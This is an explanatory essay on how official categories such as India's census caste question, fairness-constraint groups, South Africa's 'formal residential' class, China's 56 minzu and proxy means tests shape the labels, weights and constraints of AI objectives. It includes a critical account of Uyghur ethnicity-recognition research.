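People may also pronounce the caste name Balija as Balaja. In an invented example, a district has 60,000 Balijas, and enumerators write "Balija" for 45,000 of them and "Balaja" for the rest. A table made directly from these answers would show two castes, with the Balija count a quarter too low. A program could fix this by merging names that differ by one letter, as long as it didn't also merge unrelated castes with similar names.

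That program would not match Kapu and Telaga, names that may denote the same caste but look nothing alike. Somebody would have to write a rule that Telaga means Kapu. Bajaj adds that there are different Kapu groups, so a rule applied everywhere could put Telagas together with unrelated Kapus.

Bhandari and Modi present the opposite problem. Even when the spelling is consistent, each name belongs to different communities in different regions, so a national total for "Modi" would combine them. Sorting the answers by state would separate many of these communities, but it could misclassify a family that moved to a state where its name belongs to another community.

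Merging caste names aggressively reduces splitting errors, which create false castes, but increases lumping errors, which combine distinct castes. Bajaj's solution is to match each answer against cleaned-up Central and State lists during the household visit, while the enumerator can still ask follow-up questions.

### The dispute over question 10

The cabinet approved a caste count in April 2025, and on 14 August 2026 the Registrar General notified the forty questions for the census. Question 10 reads "Scheduled Caste (SC)/Scheduled Tribe (ST)/Caste". Enumerators record SCs and STs from the official lists. For everyone else, they write down the caste as the person states it.

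Home ministry officials defended this on principle. A senior official described a census as "not a verification exercise, only a recording exercise", according to The Wire's account of an *Indian Express* report. If a Brahmin claims to be a Yadav (a large caste that many states class as backward), the enumerator will not ask for a certificate, and the official argued that a drop-down menu would make the state share responsibility for the bad data. The Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh, a Hindu nationalist organization close to the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), also opposed using the existing lists because it feared they would entrench a classification it associates with British rule. Risley's ranking of castes in 1901 makes that worry easier to understand.

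Officials also had a more technical reason. They had considered using the Central and State lists of OBCs but decided that these listed classes rather than castes. Civilsdaily's *OBC lists were not used for Census*, a digest for civil service exam candidates, gives their examples of "local borns" in the Andaman and Nicobar Islands and tea garden workers in Assam. Some communities are also OBC in one state and SC or ST in another. Sharma (2026), in *The OBC conundrum in India's Census 2027*, traces the distinction between class and caste to the constitution, which provides for backward "classes of citizens". When its drafters asked what a backward class was, B. R. Ambedkar replied that local governments would identify them. Asking people their caste is therefore different from asking whether they are OBC, which depends on which government's list is used.

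The argument about the Brahmin is weak, since a Brahmin can type "Yadav" in an open field as easily as he can pick it from a menu. The argument about classes is better, but few of the nearly 3,000 listed communities are odd entries like the tea garden workers, and an office could have removed them. Not everyone in government agreed. The Wire reported that the social justice ministry had a meeting note revised to show that it had offered the census office its Central list. An unnamed minister admitted that the open question would probably produce results like those of 2011, and asked, "But what can we do?"

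Mallikarjun Kharge, president of the opposition Congress party, and Rahul Gandhi, who leads the opposition in the lower house, wrote to the prime minister in August to ask for "a drop-down list of castes", according to IANS's *Kharge, Rahul Gandhi write to PM Modi, flagging concerns with format* (2026). They warned that the census would record one caste under many names and would produce no OBC total, because "OBC" does not appear on the form. Their best evidence is a 2021 affidavit in which the government told the Supreme Court that a list drawn up beforehand would have worked better than the open question used in 2011.

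Congress leaders are less convincing about motive. Jairam Ramesh, the party's communications chief, called the method "deliberately flawed", but a government that gave in to a count it never much wanted could have produced the same form without planning to spoil the count. A national list would also be hard to draw up. The Centre and the states keep separate OBC lists that don't fully match, castes outside those categories have no official list, and somebody would have to rule on each doubtful pair of names, such as Bhuiyan and Musahar.

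Sen proposed a simpler single column with four options, "SC/ST/OBC/Others". The census office could tabulate the answers at once, finally producing a number to compare with Mandal's 52 percent. But four classes would be too broad to show whether a few well-off communities were taking most of the OBC quota, a question that arises when a commission tries to divide the OBCs. People would also need to know their own legal status, and in a state where a caste is on the State list but not the Central one, both "OBC" and "Others" would be correct.

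Verbatim recording has an advantage over Sen's column that officials could have stressed more. If the office keeps the original words with the place and language, a later government, a court, or a researcher with access can apply a different frame to them. Under Sen's scheme the frame would be permanent, because no other record of the answer would exist.

Chandramouli is more concerned with what happens to the data than with the form. He accepts that current figures could improve welfare and replace speculation, but says the census office must finalize and test its coding rules, including those for transliteration and ambiguous entries, before it counts anyone. He also wants Parliament to amend the Census Act of 1948, or pass a further law, to specify what caste data is for and how it may be used. Such limits matter more in 2027 than they would have in 1931, because the same form also has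 spaces for a person's Aadhaar, voter ID and passport numbers. A former deputy Registrar General told Ranjan that some of the new questions may be intended for the National Population Register, a separate list of named residents. Officials say that all answers stay confidential and are used only for statistics and planning.

The count went ahead on the government's terms. Enumerators covered Ladakh and the snow-bound parts of the Himalayas in September. On 1 December they began going door to door in Goa, Punjab, Uttar Pradesh and the rest of Uttarakhand, where they will continue until 4 January. Prokerala's *Census 2027* (2026) lists 25 January to 28 February 2027 for most of the remaining country, with a revisional round in the first days of March. The government has put the count on hold in Manipur, which has suffered ethnic violence. Households can also fill in the form online before the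 visit, presumably using their own spelling. Switching to a fixed list now would either leave the country with two kinds of caste data or require enumerators to return to places they have already counted.

### Sorting the answers with AI

Roughly a billion written answers will soon need sorting, and some people expect AI to do it. It isn't clear that the government plans this, but by September Nair had raised the idea with Bajaj, who rejected it. He said an AI model cannot correct this kind of error because a name alone does not establish a caste, and that census officials have no legal authority to combine entries once enumerators have recorded them.

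His first reason is partly right, because a name alone is not enough. But the census also records each person's residence, birthplace, religion, mother tongue and occupation. A current language model given all of that could probably separate the Modis of one region from those of another, and might do it better than a tired clerk. Bajaj's remark that "AI is not a social scientist" doesn't rule this out.

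The harder problem is what the model would learn from. Statistical offices already use machine learning, and Barragán, Pérez-Bote and colleagues (2025), in *Streamlining business functions in official statistical production with Machine Learning*, describe its uses at Spain's national statistics institute. They list automatic coding, the assignment of answers to official classifications, among the ordinary tasks where adopting AI tools is a matter of time and money. They also describe a system for finding errors, which gives each answer a score:

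score = weight × probability that the recorded answer is wrong

The weight is roughly the number of people in the population whom the respondent represents. An answer with a weight of 500 and a 10 percent chance of error scores 50, and one with a weight of 100 and a 30 percent chance scores 30, so staff check the higher-scoring answer first. The Spanish team tried this on a health survey's "social class" variable, which they derive from people's occupations. They estimated the chance of error with a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, and people then examined the answers it flagged as doubtful.

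To train such a model, an office needs past data that pairs each raw answer with a validated one, which serves as the label in the AI objective. India seems to lack a good set of such pairs for caste. The 2011 survey has millions of raw answers but no agreed correct ones, while Bihar has codes but no raw answers, because its enumerators did not record the words people spoke. Before anyone could train a model on the 2027 answers, experts would have to decide which caste each answer in a sample meant, and they would need a frame to do so. If they put Bhuiyan and Musahar under two codes, the model will learn two codes and apply them to everyone, and it will score well on any test the same experts have marked.

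A general language model could be used without this training, because it has already been trained on a great deal of text about caste. It would then rely on whatever gazetteers, official lists and websites contain about Kapus and Telagas, including the colonial material that the Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh wanted to get away from. Measuring its accuracy would still require the experts' sample.

Even a low error rate can also greatly inflate the count of a small caste. In a state of 10 million people with a caste of 20,000, a model that wrongly assigned 1 in 500 of everyone else to that caste would add almost 20,000 people, roughly doubling the caste's count. Human coders make mistakes like this too, but a model's are more likely to be systematic because it repeats the same choice whenever the same name appears in the same district.

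Bajaj's second reason, the legal one, is harder to judge because he cites no provision. Indian census staff already group the many names people give their mother tongues, so they can evidently merge answers to make a table. Merging castes has higher stakes because a community's size supports its claim to quotas and seats, but a table would not by itself change who qualifies for them. That depends on the SC and ST lists, which Parliament amends, and on the OBC lists of the Centre and the states. A model that merged Telaga into Kapu would therefore change a statistic but not either community's legal status, at least until a government or court relied on the statistic.

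Whoever groups the answers will need the authority to settle doubtful cases, with or without AI. According to Civilsdaily, the government has said the answers will be grouped after the count but has not said which body will do it. An expert group was assigned in 2015 to classify the 2011 answers, which are still unpublished.

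## Where an official category can enter an AI objective

When a statistical office groups its census answers, it produces a table of castes, languages or occupations. The easiest way to find where those categories can enter an AI objective is to write the objective out.

### The objective as a formula

Suppose a ministry holds records on n households and wants a model that predicts which of them are poor. For household i, xᵢ is what the ministry knows about it, such as its roof material and number of children, and the label yᵢ is "poor" or "not poor". The loss measures how far the model's answer, f(xᵢ), is from the label. The weight wᵢ sets how much that household counts. Training looks for the model f that makes this quantity smallest:

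average loss = [w₁ × loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + wₙ × loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)] ÷ (w₁ + … + wₙ)

If every weight is 1, this is an ordinary average. Developers can add a fairness constraint, which rules out some models however low their loss:

|error(g) − error(h)| ≤ ε, for every two groups g and h on a list G

Here error(g) is the share of group g that the model gets wrong, and ε is the largest gap the developers will accept. They then compare the trained models on a benchmark and keep the best. Finally, whoever uses the model picks a cut-off t and acts on every household with a score of t or more.

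An official category can enter at six points:

1. The set of possible labels. A program that codes castes with Bihar's list can give only the list's 215 answers.
2. The proxy target. A model meant to predict crime learns from arrests, because arrests are what police record.
3. The groups in the constraint. A lender's model has to be wrong equally often for each ethnic group on the census form.
4. The weights. A survey office counts each respondent from a thinly sampled province three times, so a mistake about one of them costs the model three times as much.
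5. The benchmark. A translation test with a thousand sentences in each official language has none in any other language.
6. The cut-off. A welfare programme pays every household whose predicted income falls below the national poverty line.

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) concentrates on two constraints other than equal error. Demographic parity requires the model to approve the same share of every group. Equalized odds requires this only among people with the same true label, so a lending model would, for example, have to approve the same share of reliable borrowers in each group. The paper describes demographic parity as a stricter version of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "four-fifths rule", under which each group's selection rate must be at least 80 percent of the highest group's. An employer that hires half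 of its white applicants would have to hire at least 40 percent of its Black applicants.

Their method enforces such a constraint by raising or lowering the penalty for answering yes on each training example, depending on the person's group. With two groups and demographic parity, the adjustments must sum to zero when weighted by each group's share of the data. If a minority makes up 20 percent of the examples and the penalty for a yes falls by 0.4 for its members, it has to rise by 0.1 for everyone else. A category in the constraint therefore changes the training penalties even for people outside the group it was meant to help. The finished model doesn't need to know anybody's group, so inspecting only its inputs may not reveal that the category was used.

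### When one group hides another

Suppose the state recognizes two ethnic groups, A and B, and the ministry has data on 1,000 people from each. Group A merges two communities, A1 and A2, that think of themselves as separate. The model makes errors on 5 percent of the 800 people in A1 (40 errors) and 25 percent of the 200 people in A2 (50 errors), so group A's error rate is 90 in 1,000, or 9 percent. If group B's error rate is also 9 percent, the model satisfies the equal-error constraint exactly, even though people in A2 are five times as likely as people in A1 to get a wrong answer.

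Now the ministry splits A in two, without changing the model. Four common ways of scoring the model give these results before and after:

| Score | Groups A and B | Groups A1, A2 and B |
|---|---|---|
| Average error over people | 9% | 9% |
| Average error over groups | 9% | 13% |
| Error of the worst-off group | 9% | 25% |
| Largest gap between groups | 0 points | 20 points |

Only the average over people stays the same, because it doesn't depend on the groups. Developers train on the other kinds of score too. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, compare several standard methods, including one that gives every group equal total weight and one that minimizes the loss of the worst-off group. Under equal group weights, the split raises A2's share of the total weight from 10 percent to a third, so each person in A2 counts more than three times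 as much as before. Each person in B counts a third less, although B's category did not change.

If the ministry insists on equal error after the split, the developers could try to bring both A1 and A2 to 9 percent, with 32 fewer mistakes in A2 and 32 more in A1. Group A's total would still be 90. If they find that nothing helps A2, the only models that pass will have error rates of about 25 percent for everybody, which means 500 mistakes instead of 180. The gap may also have an innocent cause. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) points out that even the best possible model for every subgroup will usually perform unequally across them, because the data differ between subgroups. If A2's households have irregular incomes, for example, their poverty may be harder to predict. The ministry can see that there is a gap to explain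 only if A is split.

Splitting a category on the state's forms would not by itself change the developers' list. If the developers want to split A but the records list only "A", they have to get the missing information elsewhere. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, describe three ways to get it. Asking people is probably the most accurate, but many won't answer. Paying workers to assign people to groups from photographs or text gives a fuller but less accurate record. Inferring people's groups statistically from other data is cheap and common, but it carries some of the greatest risks to accuracy and privacy. They also warn that a file of sensitive identities can be used to discriminate.

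### What a finer split costs

Smaller groups give noisier estimates. If a model is wrong about a share p of n people, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the true rate usually lies within about two standard errors of it. The standard error is 0.9 percentage points for group A, with 1,000 people, and 3.1 points for A2, with 200, so A2's true rate could be anywhere from about 19 to 31 percent. That is still clearly worse than A1's 5 percent. But developers normally test on data they have held back from training, and if they held back a tenth, they would have 20 people from A2 and perhaps five errors. The range would then be about 6 to 44 percent, and A2 might well look no worse than A1.

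Constraints have the same problem. Agarwal and colleagues prove a guarantee for demographic parity that allows a gap which, for most kinds of model, shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the group's size. Cutting a group from 1,000 examples to 200 therefore slightly more than doubles the allowed gap. If an auditor tests 40 groups that all have the same true error, an ordinary test at the 5 percent level will still flag about two of them by chance.

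The remedies all have drawbacks. *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (2023) proposes using outside data to steady the estimates, which works only if those data are comparable. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) multiplies each group's disparity by the group's share of the population before comparing it with the limit. This stops tiny groups from failing the test by chance, but it also gives the smallest communities the weakest protection.

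Kearns and colleagues describe a version of the A2 problem that arises even when each official category is sensible. Suppose half the population is Black and half white, half of each group are women, and a classifier approves only Black men and white women. Men, women, Black people and white people are each approved half the time, but Black women never are. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, and in their experiments standard methods produced similar violations on real data. Fairness can't be required for every possible subgroup, because the people a model misclassifies are themselves a subgroup, with an error rate of 100 percent. Someone therefore has to decide which subgroups count. With d yes-or-no attributes there are already 2ᵈ combinations, and checking them all is computationally hard in the worst case, though ordinary learning algorithms can often do it in practice.

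A broad racial category can hide differences among the groups within it. Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023), in *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, studied 418,000 visits to the emergency department of a Boston hospital, where patients could describe themselves as "Asian" or, more narrowly, as "Asian - Chinese", for example. They trained models to predict three outcomes (admission, intensive care or death, and a return within 72 hours) and evaluated each with four performance measures. In 9 of the 12 combinations, performance varied more among the narrow groups inside a broad one than among the four broad groups. Brazilian patients, for instance, counted as White, but the hospital admitted them less often than White patients overall, and the model missed a larger share of those who were admitted.

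Noise from small groups could have produced this pattern, so the researchers cut the broad groups down to a similar size. The spread within groups was still larger in the same combinations. For admission and for intensive care or death, a narrow group's size also had no significant relationship with the model's performance on it, so more data on Koreans or Cubans might not have closed the gap. Because the study covered only one hospital, the ranking of particular groups probably won't carry over to other places.

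Finding a gap with a category is also easier than closing the gap with it. Alloula and colleagues trained 306 models on images and text containing a cue that went with the right answer in training but not in the final test. In the chest X-ray version, the cue was a pacemaker, which the model could mistake for evidence of fluid around the lungs, and it was a more reliable guide for one sex than the other. Averaged over their four datasets, accuracy for the worse-off of the two groups was 70.5 percent with no intervention, 69.4 percent after rebalancing the training data by the category that showed the disparity, such as sex, and 77.9 percent after rebalancing by the cue and the label. The researchers knew which cue to rebalance by because they had built it in, but a ministry usually doesn't know the cue.

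They also found that dividing a group more finely made no significant difference to performance, so splitting a category is unlikely to do much harm in training. *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (2022) reports a similar result for Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders, whom the researchers treated as one group, two groups or more than ten. Training with the finest groups didn't always give the smallest gaps between those groups.

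### Input, check and target

When someone says that an AI system "uses race" or "uses caste", they could mean that the category is one of its inputs, that an auditor compares its errors across groups in that category, or that it has been trained to predict the category. These uses have quite different effects on the objective.

An official category can enter as an input, which is part of x, the information the model may draw on. Adding it leaves the objective's labels, weights and constraint unchanged, but it can still help or hurt a group. In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, adding race left overall accuracy at 76.75 percent, but the share of admitted Black patients whom the model correctly identified fell from 53.5 to 43.2 percent. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, family history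 was recorded less fully for Black participants, so a score without race underestimated their risk. Adding race raised the Black share of the half of participants at highest predicted risk from 66.1 to 74.4 percent.

An AI system's results can differ by category even when the category is not an input. COMPAS, a score American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, did not take race as an input, but journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly rated Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. Benthall and Haynes (2018), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, point out that ProPublica took each defendant's race from the records of the Broward County Sheriff's Office in Florida, which had marked 343 people as "Other". Hardly anyone in the long argument that followed asked how the sheriff's office had decided each person's race.

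The sheriff's categories were used to check COMPAS and had no part in training it, and publishing the comparison did not change any scores. A check becomes part of the objective when a decision depends on its result. If a court buys only tools that have equal error rates across the sheriff's categories, vendors will tune their tools to pass, and the check will act as a fairness constraint.

An official category affects an AI objective most directly as a target, where it supplies the labels, as in a model that sorts census answers into castes. When the category is used in a constraint, the model doesn't have to predict who belongs to it, only treat the people listed as members in a certain way. A bad category in a constraint can therefore go unnoticed for a long time, because it never makes an individual prediction look wrong.

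Benthall and Haynes argue that ignoring racial categories leaves existing inequality in the data, while using them reinforces the idea that they are natural. They suggest having an algorithm look for segregated groups in data on where people live and whom they know, and then applying the fairness constraint to those groups. That would replace the state's list in G with one that nobody has agreed to and that members might not recognize, which makes it harder to use in court or to complain about.

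### Constructs and operationalizations

The most useful tool for judging whether a category is a good one is the distinction between a construct and its operationalization. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought it from the social sciences into machine learning in *Measurement and Fairness*. A construct is something people care about but can't observe directly, such as poverty, health needs or the risk of crime. An operationalization is the procedure that produces a number to stand in for it. Operationalizing a construct always takes assumptions, and Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms people blame on algorithms come from assumptions that nobody stated or tested.

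One example is a government's definition of a month. Britain's Universal Credit benefit system added up a claimant's wages over a month that started when the person applied. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and lose benefits in May. American hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, but their models predicted future costs. Black patients had often had less access to care, so they had cost less than equally sick white patients, and in one model only 18 percent of the patients picked for extra help were Black. COMPAS, which predicts reoffending, defines it as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years", which leaves out crimes without arrests and includes wrongful arrests. Each of these measures is a proxy target, and a model can reproduce it perfectly without doing what it was meant to do.

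Jacobs and Wallach propose testing measurements for reliability and validity. A measurement is reliable if measuring the same thing twice gives the same answer. One New York City teacher's "effectiveness" score went from 6 out of 100 to 96 in a year, which suggests that the score was unreliable. A measurement is valid if the answer is right, and they divide validity into seven parts. The first six are whether the numbers look plausible, cover the whole construct and nothing else, agree with other good measures, don't correlate with measures of unrelated things, predict what they should, and support what researchers already know. The seventh is how using the numbers affects people.

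Agreement with other measures is the easiest of these to check and the most misleading for official categories. COMPAS would probably agree with any other tool that also learned from arrests. Two models trained on one ministry's list of poor households will tend to agree whether or not the list is any good. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026), a review of studies that use language models to measure social concepts, finds that researchers rely mostly on agreement with other measures.

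The distinction also helps separate uses of a category that look identical in a dataset. India's list of Scheduled Castes determines who can claim a reserved seat, so a model that predicts eligibility can use the list without any measurement gap. For a model that predicts who suffers caste discrimination, the same list is a poor operationalization because it leaves out Christians who face it. Jacobs and Wallach similarly argue that race and gender, which define groups in fairness constraints, are themselves contested constructs. A test for equal treatment by race therefore depends on an earlier measurement of race, and an error in that measurement carries through to the result.

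Generative AI makes the problem harder because the constructs are vaguer. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that AI evaluation is a social science problem, and they split measurement into four levels. The background concept is everything people might mean by a term. The systematized concept is one explicit definition. The instrument is whatever applies the definition, such as instructions for human graders, and the measurements are the results. Suppose a company wants to know how often its chatbot demeans social groups. It has to pick the groups, such as women, people over 40 and disabled people, and then list the kinds of phrases that count, such as comparisons to animals. Wallach and colleagues note that picking some groups effectively lowers the priority of the rest. In their experience, a list of phrases can also miss things that group members would have caught,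 such as calling disabled people "inspirational".

An official category can most easily enter unnoticed between the first two levels. A team that needs a list of ethnic groups quickly will probably take one from a census, and the choice is then hidden in the grading instructions. Wallach and colleagues object that machine-learning researchers often go straight from a broad concept to an instrument, which leaves outsiders only code to argue with. They want the definition written down separately so that people who don't program can dispute it. Theirs is a position paper that argues from examples. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) agrees with the diagnosis but says that the field still needs formal models to test whether a benchmark measures what its makers claim.

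Writing the definition down would help with A2 only if someone from A2 read it, or if the ministry had recorded that A2 existed.

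## Official categories as the thing predicted: neighbourhoods, ethnicity and poverty

South Africa's census gives an unusually clear example of an official category that can serve as a model's target but doesn't fit the purpose.

### Townships and suburbs

In 1950 South Africa's apartheid government passed the Group Areas Act, which forced Black, Coloured (mixed-ancestry) and Indian people out of the cities and into townships on the outskirts, where they got small, uniform plots. The country repealed its apartheid laws in 1991, but the townships are still there, some of them beside green and wealthy suburbs. Aerial photographs show the difference clearly, but the census agency, Statistics South Africa, puts both in one class, "formal residential".

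The class mostly separates ordinary housing from shack settlements. Statistics South Africa's *Appendix E*, which defines the area types of the 1996 census, describes a formal area as an "ordinary town or city area". The World Bank's *EA Type*, a catalogue entry for the 2001 census household file, lists a single "Urban Settlement" class that covered 51 percent of the records. So officials rewrote the list of area types at least twice without splitting townships from suburbs. A democratic government may have been reluctant to keep labelling places as apartheid officials had. But the government uses the census to allocate public spending, and MIT Technology Review's *How satellite images and AI could help fight spatial apartheid* (2024) reports that lumping townships with rich areas in effect hides the townships.

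The census classes don't distinguish Soweto from Sandton, one of Johannesburg's richest suburbs, so a model trained on them could score perfectly without learning the difference. In *Constructing a Visual Dataset to Study the Effects of Spatial Apartheid*, Sefala, Gebru and colleagues (2021) set out to make labels that would separate the two. Raesetje Sefala, who grew up in a township in Limpopo province, led the work. The dataset has 6,768 satellite images from 2006 to 2017, and the researchers labelled the 550 from 2011, the census year.

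The researchers started from the census agency's map, which divides the country into 103,576 enumeration areas of 100 to 250 households and assigns each area one of 11 land uses. They listed the 1,655 larger places that contained formal residential areas. Ten graduate students, who between them had grown up in all nine provinces, each reviewed the whole list and marked the places they believed were townships, often after asking relatives who lived there. The researchers counted a place as a township if three students agreed, or if only one did but Wikipedia or another outside source also listed it. The students had to remember what each place had been like in 2011, and the researchers think the most likely mistake is a township misclassified as a suburb.

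Their first model learned from the corrected census map alone. It classified 61 percent of pixels correctly, which sounds passable until one allows for chance. Farmland made up 57 percent of the training pixels, so a model could do well by answering "farm" most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed accuracy − accuracy expected by chance) ÷ (1 − accuracy expected by chance)

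The first model's κ was 0.015, which implies that chance alone would have given about 60 percent accuracy. The model did poorly because the census map records the intended use of land, and an undeveloped industrial zone looks like an empty field. The researchers then added the locations of 12.5 million buildings, from a dataset that the state electricity company Eskom helped make, and labelled only the land around buildings. Accuracy rose to 92.9 percent and κ to 0.63. They then reduced the twelve classes to four (wealthy, non-wealthy, nonresidential, and land without buildings), because even a person could not reliably tell a farmhouse from a smallholding in these images. Accuracy rose to 96.1 percent and κ to 0.76.

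They trained new models on a larger sample and counted a predicted patch as correct if its overlap with the true patch was at least half of the area the two covered together. On that test, about nine in ten of the patches the models marked as wealthy or non-wealthy were correct. Models trained on eight provinces also worked in the ninth, with an average κ of 0.77 for the better design.

The researchers split one official class because it hid townships, but their last merger put townships into a broader class, "non-wealthy", with informal settlements, villages and collective living quarters. The "wealthy" class covers suburbs, smallholdings and farms, so a farmworker's cottage presumably counts as wealthy. Property prices supported this split, and finer classes were hard to tell apart in satellite images. *Using satellite images and computer vision* (Sefala, 2020), a master's dissertation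 on an earlier version, kept townships separate among 12 classes and reached only 57 percent accuracy. But a health department that wants to know where the townships are would do better with the students' list than with the model's four classes.

The dataset is less reliable for measuring change. The researchers ran their model on 2017 images of Gauteng, the province around Johannesburg, and estimated that about 60 percent of newly developed land had become wealthy housing and about 30 percent non-wealthy. They had no 2017 labels to check this against. By the same method, only about 45 percent of wealthy pixels were still classified as wealthy six years later. More than half of Gauteng's wealthy land can't plausibly have changed type in that time, so a large part of the measured change is probably error, some of it from the difference in image resolution.

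In January 2024 the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), the nonprofit where Sefala works, shared the data with the Human Sciences Research Council, a South African policy institute that advises the government on budgets for HIV treatment. DAIR now gives the dataset to people who request it and agree to non-commercial terms, and its online map lets anyone report a wrongly labelled neighbourhood. Sefala told MIT Technology Review that she wanted the work to push the government to label townships itself.

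The restrictions reflect a reasonable worry that lenders and insurers would use such data to charge people in poor areas more. *Life Style Levels* (2026), a study of 59 cities, scores the affluence of neighbourhoods from the shapes of their buildings and explores whether the same features predict credit default. It uses a different, openly available dataset of buildings, so DAIR's form could not have prevented it.

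### Nationality in China

The South African researchers had to make their own label because the state didn't supply one. In China, the state classifies every citizen by *minzu*, usually translated as nationality or ethnic group, and prints it on the national identity card. The government recognizes 56 *minzu*, including the Han majority.

China's official list of nationalities grew out of the census of 1953 and 1954, when people could name their own nationality. They gave more than 400 names, over 200 of them in the south-western province of Yunnan. The new government had promised minorities seats in the national legislature and could not seat 400 groups. According to Thomas Mullaney's *Coming to Terms with the Nation* (2011), officials sent a team of linguists and ethnologists to Yunnan in 1954, and within months the team had reduced the 200-odd names to about 25 recognized groups. It relied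 heavily on language and borrowed much of its scheme from H. R. Davies, a British army officer who had travelled through the province decades earlier. When people the team interviewed rejected a merger, its members tried to persuade them to accept it. The team also acknowledged that some groups were not yet nationalities but could become ones, so the objectification was deliberate.

The Chinese government last added a nationality to its official list in 1979, when it recognised the Jino of Yunnan. It still classifies several hundred thousand people as "yet to be identified". A child whose parents have different nationalities is registered under only one of them, though the child's face may resemble both parents. The official label can therefore be a poor target for a program trained to predict nationality from faces.

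*Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition*, published online in a Wiley journal in 2018, used photographs of 300 students at Dalian Minzu University, a university for ethnic minorities. The students were 100 Uyghurs, 100 Tibetans and 100 Koreans, and the news site Coda Story puts the number of photographs at over 7,000. However the researchers learned each student's nationality, the three possible answers came from the official list, and the model's task was to reproduce them. It did best with a T-shaped region covering the eyes, nose and mouth, reaching 78 percent accuracy, compared with 33 percent for guessing. All the students were aged 18 to 22 and posed in good light, and none were Han, so the figure is a poor guide to how well the method would work on a street. Needham's Reuters report quotes the paper on the method's "great application potential in border control, customs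 check, and public security".

Police specifications show that working systems use the same label. Surveillance companies including Hikvision, Dahua and Uniview helped write GA/T1400.3-2017, a national standard for police video, which includes a code for ethnicity, according to the trade publication Biometric Update. Techdirt's *China Pushing Explicitly-Biased Facial Recognition Standards* quotes the surveillance-research firm IPVM, which found that the police standards refer to ethnicity only by the 56 official groups. Some tenders and products used far fewer categories. In evidence to the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry held in London, Healy (2021) described a tender from Yulin, in the southern region of Guangxi, for software that could tell two groups apart, "Uyghur, Han". IPVM's *Uniview PRC China Investigation* describes a software kit with an ethnicity field that listed only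 Uyghurs. Hikvision's guide for programmers had a yes-or-no field, "are they an ethnic minority".

The standard lists 56 categories, but the camera software used only two, and sometimes one. The category names came from the official list, and the police chose which distinction the software had to learn, so it would be wrong to blame the 1954 classification for that choice.

IPVM reports that draft government guidelines from 2017 required only 70 percent accuracy for detecting ethnicity. Suppose a camera films 100,000 people in a city, 100 of them Uyghur, and the software is right 70 percent of the time about both Uyghurs and others. It flags 70 Uyghurs and 29,970 other people, so more than 99 percent of its alerts are wrong. Police who act on these alerts will stop many non-Uyghurs because of how they look, yet each Uyghur is still more than twice as likely to be flagged as anyone else. Predicting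 ethnicity from a face is useful only when the camera can't identify the person, because the register already records the ethnicity of anyone it can name.

Journals responded slowly and on narrow grounds. The paper went viral in 2019 after a graduate student, Os Keyes, tweeted about it. Wiley defended it that November, arguing that the field benefits from "expanding beyond white, Caucasian subjects". That is a fair point about face recognition, which identifies individuals, but this research sorted people into ethnic groups. Curtin University in Australia, which employed one of the authors, found in 2021 that he had obtained neither informed consent nor ethical approval, and asked for a retraction. IPVM's *PRC Minority Ethnicity Recognition Research Targeted Uyghurs, Breached Ethical Standards* adds that the consent form did not indicate that the study would sort people by ethnicity. The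 Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), another publisher, retracted a different paper based on the same faces, because somebody had deleted the database and the authors would not confirm that they had consent. Wiley issued an expression of concern in 2020. The corrected version, *Correction to "Expression of Concern"* (2024), does not object to the ethnic labels and concerns only the dates of the images, which the authors claimed to have collected in 2014, although some seem to have appeared in work from 2012 or earlier.

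Companies mostly responded by removing material. Uniview took its software kit off its website. Hikvision had said that it phased out minority recognition in 2018, but Rollet and Kashga (2023) found the yes-or-no field in its live guide five years later, and Hikvision removed it when IPVM asked for comment. Outsiders can learn little from these deletions about what the installed cameras still do.

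### Poverty as a regression

Poverty has no identity card. Most poor countries have many informal workers and few payslips, so a welfare office can't simply check incomes. Many use a *proxy means test* instead, which predicts what a household consumes from things an official can see. It is usually a plain linear regression with a few dozen inputs, and it is an AI objective in the sense used here, with labels, a loss and a cut-off. The office builds one roughly like this:

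1. Interviewers for a national survey visit several thousand households and decide who belongs to each. A common rule counts people who share meals and have lived there for at least six of the past twelve months.
2. They ask what the household consumed, often food over the past week and other things over a longer period. Statisticians put prices on crops the family grew and ate itself.
3. Statisticians divide the total by the number of members, or by a count in which children weigh less than adults, and take the logarithm. This is the label.
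4. A regression finds the weights b that best predict the label from proxies x, such as roof material, schooling and whether there is a fridge: predicted log consumption = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ.
5. Officials collect only the proxies from everyone who applies, compute the score, and pay the households that fall below a line.

The survey's definitions affect the result in the first three steps, before anyone fits a model. Suppose a family of five consumes $9.50 a day in total and the poverty line is $2 a person. At $1.90 each, they are poor. If the eldest son works in the city for seven months of the year, the survey excludes him under the six-month rule. The same total divided among the remaining four is $2.38 each, so they are not poor. The roof and the fridge are the same in both cases, but the regression is fitted to a different value.

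Lori Beaman and Andrew Dillon (2012) randomly gave interviewers in Mali different definitions of a household. The definition changed who counted as a member and raised some estimates of households' total assets and consumption, but made little difference to figures per adult. How a survey measures consumption seems to matter more. In Tanzania, Kathleen Beegle and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned households to eight ways of measuring it. People reported less when they recalled their spending than when each person kept a diary, and the gap was larger in poorer households. A country that switches from one method to the other will therefore change its labels most for the poorer households the test is meant to find.

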